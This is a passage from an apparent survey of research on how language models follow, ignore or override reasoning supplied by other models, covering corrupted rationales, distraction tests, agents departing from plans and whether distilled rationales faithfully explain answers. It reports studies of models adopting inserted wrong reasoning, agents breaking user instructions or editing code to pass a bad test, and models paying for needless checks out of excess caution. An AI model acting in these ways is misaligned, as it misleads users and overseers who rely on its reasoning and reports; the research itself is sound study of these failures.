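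Newer and larger models also show mixed results. In *AgentBaton* (2026), one model started an agent task, such as software work, and another took over after 30% or 75% of the first model's steps. When GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 handed over to a weaker model, accuracy was usually higher if the earlier work was put directly into the weaker model's context rather than in a log file. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed, possibly because OpenAI does not expose its full chain of thought. When the weaker model handed over to a stronger one, the log file generally worked at least as well, so stronger models may need the full text less.

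### Agreement as a signal to stop

Cheng and colleagues suggest a practical use for these results. If several models that are cheap to run give the same answer from an unfinished rationale, the more expensive model writing the rationale could stop early. This check would not require the correct answer.

They simulated two versions of this rule on completed reasoning. The first stops at the first prefix where all the answerers agree, and the second waits until they all give the same answer at two prefixes in a row. If the answerers never agree, the system uses the complete reasoning. On AIME, with four answerers in the forced mode, the first version lowered accuracy by 11.93 percentage points compared with the author working alone. The table shows the results for the second version, also with four answerers.

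| | Forced: change in accuracy (points) | Forced: reasoning used (%) | Free: change in accuracy (points) | Free: reasoning used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | +1.51 | 81.56 | −0.74 | 73.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | −2.76 | 67.29 | −0.73 | 55.86 |
| ZebraLogic | −0.56 | 93.87 | +0.28 | 89.18 |

The savings are largest on MMLU-Pro, where the answerers already know many of the answers, and smallest on ZebraLogic, where they have to agree on a whole table. In the free mode, the figures exclude the text the answerers write, so the real savings would be smaller.

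On AIME, agreement in the forced mode mostly shows that the author has stated its answer. With four answerers, 91.67% of the agreements under the slower rule came after the correct answer appeared, compared with 66.89% under the quicker one. Their answers are therefore not four independent opinions. If the author writes "16 mL" in the syrup rationale, four answerers that copy it will agree on 16 mL, and the system will stop before the author can check its sum.

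## Following, ignoring and overriding supplied reasoning

An answerer that copies 16 mL from the faulty syrup rationale gives the child too little medicine. One that rejects every rationale would avoid this mistake, but it would also keep its own mistakes when the rationale was correct. To judge whether an answerer was right to accept a rationale, we need to know whether the rationale was sound and what the answerer would have said without it.

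### When to follow and when to override

An answerer overrides a rationale when it reads the rationale but gives an answer that the rationale doesn't support. Here, a rationale is sound if its steps are correct and lead to the right answer.

| Rationale | Answerer alone | If it follows the rationale | If it overrides the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Wrong | Warranted trust: it corrects its mistake | Stubbornness: it usually stays wrong |
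| Sound | Right | It stays right | It makes a new mistake |
| Unsound | Right | Gullibility: it gives up a right answer | Warranted override: it stays right |
| Unsound | Wrong | It adopts the author's mistake | It usually stays wrong, but may repair both mistakes |

Suppose the answerer, working alone, omits the conversion from milligrams to millilitres and reports 420 mL. It should accept a sound rationale, which shows the missing division. An answerer that would have reached 21 mL alone should reject the faulty rationale, which drops a carry. In the last row, the answerer that omits the conversion could take the division from the faulty rationale, correct the dropped carry, and reach 21 mL, which neither model would have reached alone.

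An answerer that accepts every rationale will correct its mistakes whenever the author is right, so a good outcome on one question can be luck. Distinguishing good judgement from deference requires both sound and unsound rationales, as in the earlier example with 100 questions.

Research on how people use advice and automation makes a similar distinction. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) applies it to language models and also considers the effort of checking. A check is wasted if it can't change the decision, but even a reliable contribution may need one if a mistake would be very harmful. For example, redoing one multiplication takes little effort compared with the harm of giving a child the wrong dose.

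### Four authors and seven answerers

Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often answerers showed warranted trust and how often they were gullible. The four author models were Gemma 3 (27 billion weights), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Phi-4-Reasoning, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion). The seven answerers had between 2 and 70 billion weights. Each author model wrote one rationale per question, and every answerer received the same text, which gives 28 author-answerer pairs on each of four question sets. The sets were GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (school science), and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

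The study has three measures, each expressed as a percentage:

verifiability = questions where the answerer matches the author ÷ all questions

correctability = wrong answers that become right with a sound rationale ÷ questions the answerer gets wrong alone

deceptiveness = right answers that become wrong with a corrupted rationale ÷ questions the answerer gets right alone

Verifiability covers every question, including those the author got wrong. For the other two measures, the researchers kept only questions that all four authors had answered correctly. To produce the corrupted rationales, they told each author to rewrite its own reasoning with one subtle but fatal error, keep the length and tone, and leave out the final answer. These are the averages over all 28 pairs:

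| | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the author (%) | 96.6 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| Errors repaired (%) | 73.2 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Right answers overturned (%) | 49.2 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 29.9 |

Agreement may be higher in arithmetic because the steps lead to a single number, whereas a science rationale can leave several options open. Most answerers also did badly at arithmetic on their own, so they had no good answer to prefer over the author's. Aggarwal and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of task differ in both respects.

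Their main finding concerns which model matters more. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest averages.

| | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired: gap between answerers | 50 | 45 | 50 | 34 |
| Errors repaired: gap between authors | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers overturned: gap between answerers | 36 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
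| Right answers overturned: gap between authors | 62 | 58 | 43 | 38 |

The benefit of a sound rationale depended mostly on which model was answering, while the harm from a corrupted one depended mostly on which model wrote it. The most misleading writers were largely the same across answering models, but there was very little overlap in the most helpful ones.

On GSM8K, the answerers that accepted more corrections tended to be harder to mislead. Phi-4 repaired 99% of its errors and lost 27% of its right answers, while Falcon 3 repaired 49% and lost 61%. Evidently the models differed in how competently they read the rationales, not only in how readily they deferred to them. Size doesn't explain this well, since Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, was easier to mislead than Phi-4, with 14 billion, on all four datasets.

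### Problems with the measurements

The overturned answers are hard to interpret because the prompt included an instruction to answer "using the logic provided". An answerer that follows faulty logic to its conclusion has complied with the prompt, even if it detected the error. The experiment therefore measures obedience as well as judgement, and the answerers might have rejected more corrupted rationales under an instruction to check them.

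Some of the unaided scores also look oddly low. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights got only 304 of 833 GSM8K problems right, probably because it gave a bare number without writing out any working. Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights got 50 of 757 ARC questions right, when random guessing among four options would get about 189. Ignorance alone is unlikely to produce a score that far below chance, so many of its answers may have been in the wrong format. The same model had the highest repair rate on ARC, at 95%, and some of those repairs may have corrected the format of an answer rather than a scientific mistake. Without this model, the gap between answerers on ARC falls from 50 points to 24, which is still larger than the gap between authors.

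Mistral 7B has a similar problem. It agreed with the authors 97% of the time on GSM8K and 96% on SVAMP, but only 42% on ARC and 33% on CommonsenseQA. It would have agreed more often on ARC and CommonsenseQA if it had ignored every rationale and repeated the answers it gave when working alone. On ARC, 581 of those answers were correct on questions that all four authors also got right, so repeating them would have produced agreement with each author on at least 581 of the 1,172 questions, or about 50%. The equivalent figure for CommonsenseQA is 41%. The rationales or the way the prompt presented them must therefore have disrupted its answers.

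Some of the corrupted rationales were incoherent. Two people and a language model judged whether each rationale in a sample of 1,000 was coherent, meaning a recognisable attempt at the question, however mistaken. All three agreed on 925, of which they judged 227 (24.5%) incoherent. Incoherent text may change an answer by disrupting the model's processing, without the model following any reasoning in it. The experiment had no condition with irrelevant text to show how often this happens.

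DeepSeek-R1 often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct version. Its rationales overturned only 11% to 17% of right answers, compared with 54% to 77% for Phi-4-Reasoning. Excluding DeepSeek-R1 reduces the gap between the models writing the reasoning on GSM8K from 62 points to 45, and excluding Phi-4-Reasoning as well leaves 8 points between the remaining two. The finding that harm depends mostly on which model wrote the reasoning therefore largely reflects how willing and able these models were to write sabotage on request. The study doesn't show which models do the most damage with their ordinary mistakes.

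Aggarwal and colleagues wrote 250 new questions in the style of each set and found the same patterns, so familiarity with the original questions doesn't explain the results. Even Phi-4, the hardest answerer to mislead, was fully susceptible to misleading reasoning from Phi-4-Reasoning, which Microsoft built from Phi-4. This is only one pair, but it fits the concern that related models miss the same errors.

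### Agreement on wrong answers

Pal and colleagues put one model's reasoning in the part of the answerer's context where its own reasoning would normally go, without instructing the answerer to use someone else's logic. They first removed explicit statements of the answer. Their main test gave five open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. Shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%. On a second test, where models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

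Many of the answers the models agreed on in MedCalc-Bench were wrong. Average accuracy was 32% when the models used their own reasoning and never rose above 40% with any of the shared reasoning. Two models can't agree on right answers more often than they are right, so at least 26 of the 66 points of agreement must be on wrong answers. The reasoning led different models to the same wrong answers even without stating them.

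Reasoning from a weak model could also lower a stronger model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the questions right with no reasoning and 43% with its own, but only 24% with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-weight Nvidia model. Conversely, the Nvidia model improved from 14% with its own reasoning to 34% with QwQ-32B's.

Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then gave each model's reasoning to the original five models. When the reasoning came from a small DeepSeek model, training raised agreement among the five from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy hardly changed (30% before, 29% after). With a small Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%. Training can therefore make a model's reasoning more persuasive to other models without making it more useful to them.

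### Recovering from a distraction

In Li and Goyal's distraction test, a model has to discard a fragment of reasoning about an unrelated question. The researchers chose 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They inserted the fragment at one of five points in the model's own correct reasoning, after the words "Wait. Let me think". The fragment was the first fifth of the model's reasoning about the other question, so a model that carried on with it would solve the wrong problem.

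The average recovery rate of 74.9% hides large differences, and skill at mathematics was a poor guide to which models would do well:

| Model | Average score on mathematics tests (%) | Recovery from distraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |

AM-Thinking-32B had the highest test score of the 15 models and the second-lowest recovery rate. On coding problems, average recovery was 59.1%. The results were similar when the distracting text came from other models, so the findings aren't limited to text a model wrote itself.

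Distractions did the most harm at the beginning, before the model had written anything about its own question. R1-Qwen-32B recovered from 21% of these, compared with 70.5% when the distraction came a fifth of the way through. Models usually begin by restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test but kept the model's first paragraph. For distractions at the beginning, this raised average recovery from about 56% to 85%. But it sometimes lowered recovery when the distraction came late. With distractions four fifths of the way through, Qwen3-30B-A3B's recovery fell from 95.5% to 66%. A system designer could still try having the answerer restate the task before it receives another model's reasoning.

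Students can inherit this weakness from their teacher. Li and Goyal showed this by training small Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students did about equally well on ordinary mathematics, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B were clearly worse at recovering. Since every solution in the training data was correct, filtering out wrong answers would not have prevented this.

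Reinforcement learning removed the gap. It raised the recovery of AM-Thinking-32B's students by 15.3 to 28.9 points, while their test scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6. Li and Goyal suggest, but haven't tested, that students copying correct solutions see only successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes them to failed ones and rewards them for recovering.

### Why partial reasoning helps in some studies

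Li and Goyal also gave models sound but unfinished reasoning from a stronger model. As the previous section explained, the results on mathematics depend heavily on which problems the researchers choose:

| How the researchers chose the problems | Right answers with another model's partial reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| The answerer always solved them alone | 98.1 to 99.7 |
| The answerer solved them at most once in eight attempts | 19.7 to 35.0 |
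| Every one of the ten models solved them at most once in eight attempts | 3.0 to 9.2 |

The answerer needs no help with the problems in the first row. Ten models failed to solve those in the last row, and the steps left after the partial reasoning are often too hard as well. Partial reasoning can help most with problems that the answerer sometimes solves. The tests by Cheng and colleagues included such problems, which is probably much of the reason their results were more encouraging.

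R1-Qwen-32B solved 4.1% of the hardest problems with a fifth of the stronger model's reasoning and 14.2% with four fifths, so the low scores don't mean that the models ignored the help. An unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, because Qwen3-1.7B did better with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 than with reasoning from Qwen3-235B, one of the models that taught it. On its own set of hard problems, it solved 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 25.6% with Qwen3-235B's.

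The answerer's ability still matters with the newest models. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that strong models could use GPT-6 Astra's terse reasoning almost fully, while weaker models benefited less and sometimes missed an answer written in it.

### When a good answerer gets worse

A rationale that would help a weak answerer can harm a strong one, which has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. Let s be the share of rationales that are sound, g the answerer's unaided accuracy, c the share of its errors that sound rationales repair, and d the share of its right answers that unsound ones overturn. If the author's mistakes are unrelated to the answerer's, and we ignore rarer changes in the other direction, then:

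change in accuracy = s(1 − g)c − (1 − s)gd

With the GSM8K averages from Aggarwal and colleagues, c is 0.732 and d is 0.492. An answerer that gets 60% right on its own gains if slightly more than half of the rationales are sound, while one that gets 95% right gains only if about 93% are sound. These thresholds are only illustrative, because c and d differ between models and ordinary mistakes may be less misleading than deliberate ones.

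Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that the same proposed answers improved weaker models and harmed stronger ones. Their experiments covered 12 models and more than ten million trials. The proposals came from sources such as tools and did not include full rationales. Models were more likely to accept a wrong proposal if they were already inclined to make that mistake.

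In one of their examples, the question is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator reports 137 instead of 127. Let q be the probability that the model gives to each answer beforehand, and p the probability afterwards. Kawada and Kellis describe the change as follows:

log[p(137) ÷ p(127)] = w × log[q(137) ÷ q(127)] + push from the calculator

An ideal reasoner gives its initial view full weight (w = 1). On arithmetic, the models' measured values of w were between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially considers 127 ten times as likely as 137. With w = 0.4, that advantage shrinks to about 2.5 times, and much weaker evidence from the calculator is enough to change the answer. The models also gave their initial view less weight when a value came from a tool than when a user stated it.

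A model that can detect a mistake may still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem with that proposal in the context. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong proposals they had correctly rejected when checking. System designers therefore can't assume that a model that passes an error-detection test will override faulty reasoning when it answers.

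Letting the answerer work on the problem first can help. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes tests of 23 models that saw a group of peers' answers. Most interventions made models better at resisting wrong peers only by making them less willing to accept right ones. When the models reasoned first, resistance improved by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6 on subjects where they could derive the answer. Neither changed much on recall questions. For example, an answerer can calculate the syrup dose before reading a rationale, but it can't derive the syrup's concentration if it doesn't know it.

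### Trust in newer models

Models from 2026 sometimes rely on a partner too much and sometimes too little. Chu and Huang tested seven of them in 324 scenarios where the model had to decide three times whether to rely on, check, help or replace an imperfect partner. The instructions gave the rules for the partner's performance and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B.

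Many of the mistakes came from excessive caution. In 32 scenarios where checking cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In another scenario, the best policy was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a pay-for-performance contract if the partner failed. Both models correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much in both cases. They picked the pay-for-performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

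These scenarios describe how reliable a partner is but include no reasoning to read. Models can be far too trusting when the supplied text is in their own reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which researchers wrote a wrong conclusion into the reasoning of four sizes of Qwen3. The models gave the inserted answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though they had enough evidence to answer correctly. When old reasoning was already in the context, replacing it with reasoning based on correct evidence fixed more failures than adding better evidence beside it.

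*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another test of this kind, in which researchers inserted hints that discouraged models from including something that appeared in over 99% of their normal answers. DeepSeek-R1 still included it in 26% of cases when the hint was extreme and in 44% when it was plausible. The Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of cases with either kind of hint.

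The position of the text may explain part of this. Aggarwal and colleagues put the rationale in the prompt under the label "Logic", which separates it from the answerer's own work. Text in the reasoning section has no such label, and Napa and colleagues found that most models can barely detect when someone has altered their reasoning. But these experiments also used different models, questions and kinds of text, so comparing their results can't show how much the position matters.

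### Agents that depart from a plan

A plan is a rationale for what to do next, and an agent can depart from it at many points. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 attempts by four models to fix real software bugs. The plan came from the software around the model, not from another model. It told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix, but nothing forced the agent to follow these steps.

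The researchers scored each attempt on three things: how many of the plan's phases the agent carried out, how many came in the right order, and how far it stayed within the plan. The last score falls if the agent adds other kinds of work. They combined the scores as follows:

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

An agent that writes its test before looking for the relevant code, then does the rest in order, scores 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of about 0.91.

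Agents often left out or reordered phases of the plan, sometimes for good reason. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproducing test on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. When the researchers changed the plan to put the fix before the test, Devstral-small kept writing the test first. The changed order moderately lowered its success rate, so keeping the test first was probably sensible.

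DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, but its performance still dropped substantially when the researchers removed the plan. An investigator who only compared the agent's actions with the plan would have underestimated the plan's effect.

Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates for all four models, which suggests that models sometimes depart from the plan because it loses influence as the context fills up. But following the plan was sometimes harmful. Agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, and in some of these cases the plan had led them to write an incorrect test, after which they kept changing the code to pass it.

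Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Part of their evidence is weak, because DeepSeek-R1 began producing badly formatted commands when they removed the reproduction phase. These errors occurred in 349 attempts and may have little to do with the plan's quality.

An agent can also leave a plan unfinished without overriding it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures how many of the still-necessary steps an agent completes within its action limit. This avoids penalising an agent for skipping a step that has become unnecessary, but an agent that reaches the limit can get the same score as one that abandons the plan.

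*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied problems that people reported when delegating work to agents. In 11.5% of reports, an agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had agreed to. In another 13.0%, an agent broke explicit instructions. People seldom complain when an agent ignores a bad step and succeeds, so these figures don't measure how often agents override a plan or how often they are right to do so.

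## Rationale distillation: training one model on another's reasoning

After rationale distillation, a student answers without its teacher's text in its context, so an investigator can edit only the rationale the student writes. Whether that rationale is related to the student's answer depends first on how the developer arranged the training text.

### What the student learns to predict

The teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, and the developer usually discards the examples with wrong answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable. For a question q and a target text t, training reduces this loss:

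loss(q → t) = −[sum over the tokens of t of log P(token | q, earlier tokens of t)]

Suppose the target is "28 × 15 = 420 mg, then 420 ÷ 20 = 21 mL". If the student gives the first "420" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.11. The loss counts every token equally, so an unexpected word adds as much to the loss as an equally unexpected number.

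In the standard layout, the target is the rationale r followed by the answer a, so the student learns to write its reasoning and then answer with that reasoning in its context. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, made the rationale and the answer separate tasks instead. A prefix on the question tells the student which of the two to produce, and the loss is a weighted sum:

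total loss = loss(q → a) + λ × loss(q → r)

λ sets how much weight the rationales get in training. After training, the student can answer without writing a rationale, so running it takes little compute. Hsieh and colleagues also considered giving the student the rationale as an extra input, but the teacher would then have to write one for every new question.

Training on separate tasks worked well by the standards of the time. The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and the smallest students had 220 million. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples beat a student trained without rationales on all of them. A student with 770 million weights beat PaLM on one benchmark.

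### Why separate tasks leave the answer unexplained

The standard loss splits into two parts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

loss(q → r, a) = loss(q → r) + loss(q, r → a)

The last term rewards the student for an answer that is probable given the question and the rationale. With separate tasks, no term contains both the rationale and the answer, so a student could do well on each task even if its rationale and answer disagree.

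The separation also holds when the student is in use. It might report 16 mL when asked for the child's dose, and write a sound calculation that ends in 21 mL when asked separately for a rationale. Editing that rationale can't change the dose, because the student produced the dose in a run that didn't contain the rationale, so its reliance on the rationale is zero by construction. The two outputs will still often agree, because both come from the same weights and the same question.

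For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) rejected separate tasks in *SCOTT*, along with designs where the student answers before explaining. The standard layout at least allows the rationale to influence the answer.

A rationale written after the answer can't influence that answer, but it may still be useful in training. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) compared students trained to write the rationale before the answer with students trained to write it afterwards. On one question set, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, scored 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the answer first. The researchers then shuffled the tokens within each training rationale. With the answer first, GPT-2 still scored 69.6%, so whatever it gained from the rationales did not depend on the order of the steps. With the rationale first, it had to answer with the shuffled text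 it had just written in its context, and its score fell to 34.6%.

### Predicting the student's answer from its rationale

Researchers often judge distilled rationales by whether they help an observer predict the student's answer. The observer, known as a simulator, is usually another language model. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a version of this test, called LAS, that allows for explanations that give the answer away. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. For each group of explanations, leaking and non-leaking, they calculate:

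gain = simulator's accuracy with question and explanation − its accuracy with the question alone

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Averaging the two groups equally matters because leaking is so common. By their estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset and about 97% in another leaked the answer.

Suppose a student writes 100 rationales, 90 of which leak the answer. On those 90 questions, the simulator predicts 45 answers correctly without the rationale and all 90 with it, a gain of 50 points. On the other ten, it predicts five correctly either way, a gain of zero. LAS averages the two gains, giving 25 points. A plain difference over all 100 questions would be 45 points, all of it from the leaking rationales.

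Later distillation papers kept the name LAS but used the plain difference. One is Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, who call their own training method CasCoD. Their teacher was ChatGPT and their student was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They used two simulators:

| Who wrote the rationale | ChatGPT as simulator | GPT-4 as simulator | Average |
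|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Student, rationale then answer | 40.8 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Student, CasCoD | 40.8 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Student, separate tasks | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.25 |

The student's rationale was almost useless for predicting the student's answer, scoring 3.25, as the argument about separate tasks predicts. With GPT-4 as the simulator, the rationale didn't help at all.

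The score of 35.3 is harder to interpret. It shows that the rationale and answer usually fit each other, but they would also fit if the student settled on an answer first and then wrote a rationale to suit it. Hase and colleagues found that models writing explanations for a given answer scored higher on LAS than models writing them from the question alone. Leakage may also have inflated the score. Dai and colleagues separated the rationale from the answer at the phrase "Therefore, the answer is", but the earlier steps can easily reveal the answer. An experiment would have to change the rationale to establish that the student relies on it.

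CasCoD trains the student on the two parts of the standard loss separately and gives the rationale more weight. Dai and colleagues suspected that students settle on an answer as soon as they have read the question. To check, they compared the answers the standard student gave immediately with those it gave after writing a rationale. On a set of exam questions, 82.2% of the immediate answers that were wrong were also wrong after the rationale, which fits their suspicion. But only 30.6% of the immediate answers that were right were still right. Some of those right answers had probably been lucky guesses, but writing the rationale evidently changed many answers, mostly for the worse.

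### Making a student depend on its rationale

Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in each of a student's rationales with random ones and had the student answer from the damaged text. For a student trained on human-written rationales, accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell by only 1.1 points. This student's answers depended little on its rationales, even though the standard layout let it use them.

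They blamed this partly on the training text. In a sample of 100 rationales written by GPT-3, 42% added no information to the question, and 37% did not justify the answer. Such text does little to teach a student to connect its rationale to its answer. When asked to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, their own teacher, an open model with 20 billion weights, wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit.

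Their remedy had two parts. The first, contrastive decoding, changes how the teacher picks each word. The teacher gets the right answer, and the software chooses the word with the highest value of:

log P(word | right answer) + log[P(word | right answer) ÷ P(word | wrong answer)]

The context also includes the question and the earlier words each time. The second term favours words that become more likely when the teacher is given the right answer instead of a wrong one, so it penalises filler that would fit either answer. Human raters judged that 63% of the resulting rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

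The second part, counterfactual training, resembles the training that Paul and colleagues later used in FRODO. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student learns to give the wrong answer when such a rationale is in its context. In the syrup example, it would learn to report 16 mL after the faulty addition. The student can't do this by matching questions to answers, because the answer to the same question now depends on the rationale.

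Both changes made students more sensitive to damaged rationales and more likely to benefit from improved ones, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales, as measured by the simulator score, probably because they could answer more questions directly.

The method did less well in Dai and colleagues' comparison, where it scored 32.8 with the simulators, below the 35.3 for standard training. They describe only its counterfactual data, so they may have tested it without the contrastive decoding.

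All these student models are small and old, so their scores are out of date. The layout argument applies to a model of any size, but newer experiments test the connection between the reasoning steps and the answer more directly.

### Correct steps followed by wrong answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) uses tasks where a program can check the reasoning steps. In one example, the student gets a dated list of a man's jobs and has to say who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct rationale first classifies the time relation in the question as "during", then picks out the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

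The researchers trained students on correct rationales of this kind, on rationales with the wrong classification and the wrong fact, and on answers alone. The final answers in the training data were always right. These are the results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights:

| Training text | Time questions: right answers (%) | Web search questions: right answers (%) | Simple stories: right answers (%) |
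|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 44.7 | 33.4 | 96.5 |
| Correct rationales and answers | 39.6 | 33.7 | 94.4 |
| Incorrect rationales and answers | 45.6 | 28.9 | 86.2 |

The stories give the clearest evidence that a student can answer without using its rationale. The student trained on incorrect rationales never picked out the right facts in its own rationales, yet it answered 86.2% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered directly from the question. The evidence from the time questions is less clear, because the student trained on incorrect rationales still named the right fact 73.6% of the time.

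The Llama student trained on correct rationales also gave wrong answers after writing correct rationales. This happened with 51.8% of its correct rationales on the time questions, 94.76% on the web searches and 5.5% on the stories. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights had similar rates. The paper describes these figures as shares of all test questions, but the Llama student found the right passage for only 21.4% of the web searches, so they must be shares of the correct rationales.

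The 94.76% probably overstates the problem. For a web search, a correct rationale only names the type of question and a relevant paragraph, so the student still has to find the answer in that paragraph and word it. Strict marking may also have rejected acceptable wordings, since the untrained models scored 0% and 1.7%. On the time questions, though, the correct fact nearly always contains the answer, and the student still got about half of them wrong. A reader who checks the steps in such a student's rationale can't assume that the answer follows from them.

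Bhambri and colleagues also compared how well different rationales teach with how readable people find them. They trained four models on the time questions using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, summaries of it, explanations of it, or the short program-written rationales. R1's own reasoning produced the most accurate students in three of the four cases, and the program-written rationales produced the least accurate. They then showed 100 people five examples each, with 25 people for each kind of text. Here are some of the ratings on a five-point scale:

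| | R1's reasoning | Summary of R1 | Program-written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the text explained the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.31 |

Students performed best when trained on the reasoning that was hardest to read. Length may explain both results, because R1's long reasoning gives a student more room to compute but also takes people longer to read. So a developer who wants an accurate student has no automatic incentive to choose rationales that people can check.

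### Correct answers with invalid steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch on worked solutions written by a program. This tests the same kind of training as distillation, but with perfect training text and no teacher model. The problems required at most 15 operations in training and up to 23 in testing.

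One problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh with 21 manatees, each of which has 18 ilea and 21 salivary glands. To pass the check, a step has to use the right quantities as well as reach the right number. A rationale would fail if it found the organs per manatee by adding the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea, even though both sums are 39.

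| Operations needed | Right answers out of 4,096 | Right answers with an invalid rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

On problems like those in training, right answers almost always had valid rationales. On the hardest problems, nearly a third of right answers had invalid ones, although the model had trained only on valid examples and had no incentive to hide anything.

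The program could not parse 352 of the 750 invalid rationales, and a human reader would probably notice the faults in these too. Another 384 were well formed and arithmetically correct but used the wrong quantities, or names that were not in the problem. These are more worrying because a reader can find the mistake only by comparing each step with the question.

Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid rationale does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They did not test whether the rationales recorded the computation behind the answers, and they say that results from such small models don't transfer directly to the most capable ones. But the experiment does show that a right answer doesn't prove the steps are valid, especially on problems harder than those in training.

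They also deliberately damaged the training rationales. In one version, they jumbled the words in the first 30% of each rationale's sentences. The resulting model never wrote a valid rationale, but it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for a model trained without rationales. Evidently, a rationale can help a model compute the answer even when a reader can't follow it. But models trained on rationales from unrelated problems solved only 81.7% of problems of up to 15 operations, compared with 87.6% for those trained without rationales.

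The original model's rationales almost never contained unnecessary steps because the program that wrote its training examples left them out. Earlier researchers had taken this concise style as evidence of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its rationales for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

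### Tracing sentences to the teacher

A student trained on another model's reasoning may likewise write rationales that reflect the teacher's habits more than its own way of solving the problem. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to separate the two. They took rationales that distilled students had written for new questions and measured each sentence's probability in context under the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.

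They then sorted the sentences into four kinds. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Kind of sentence | Teacher | Student before distillation | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| From the original student | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Boosted | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

A boosted sentence is one that both models found about equally likely beforehand and that distillation made more likely.

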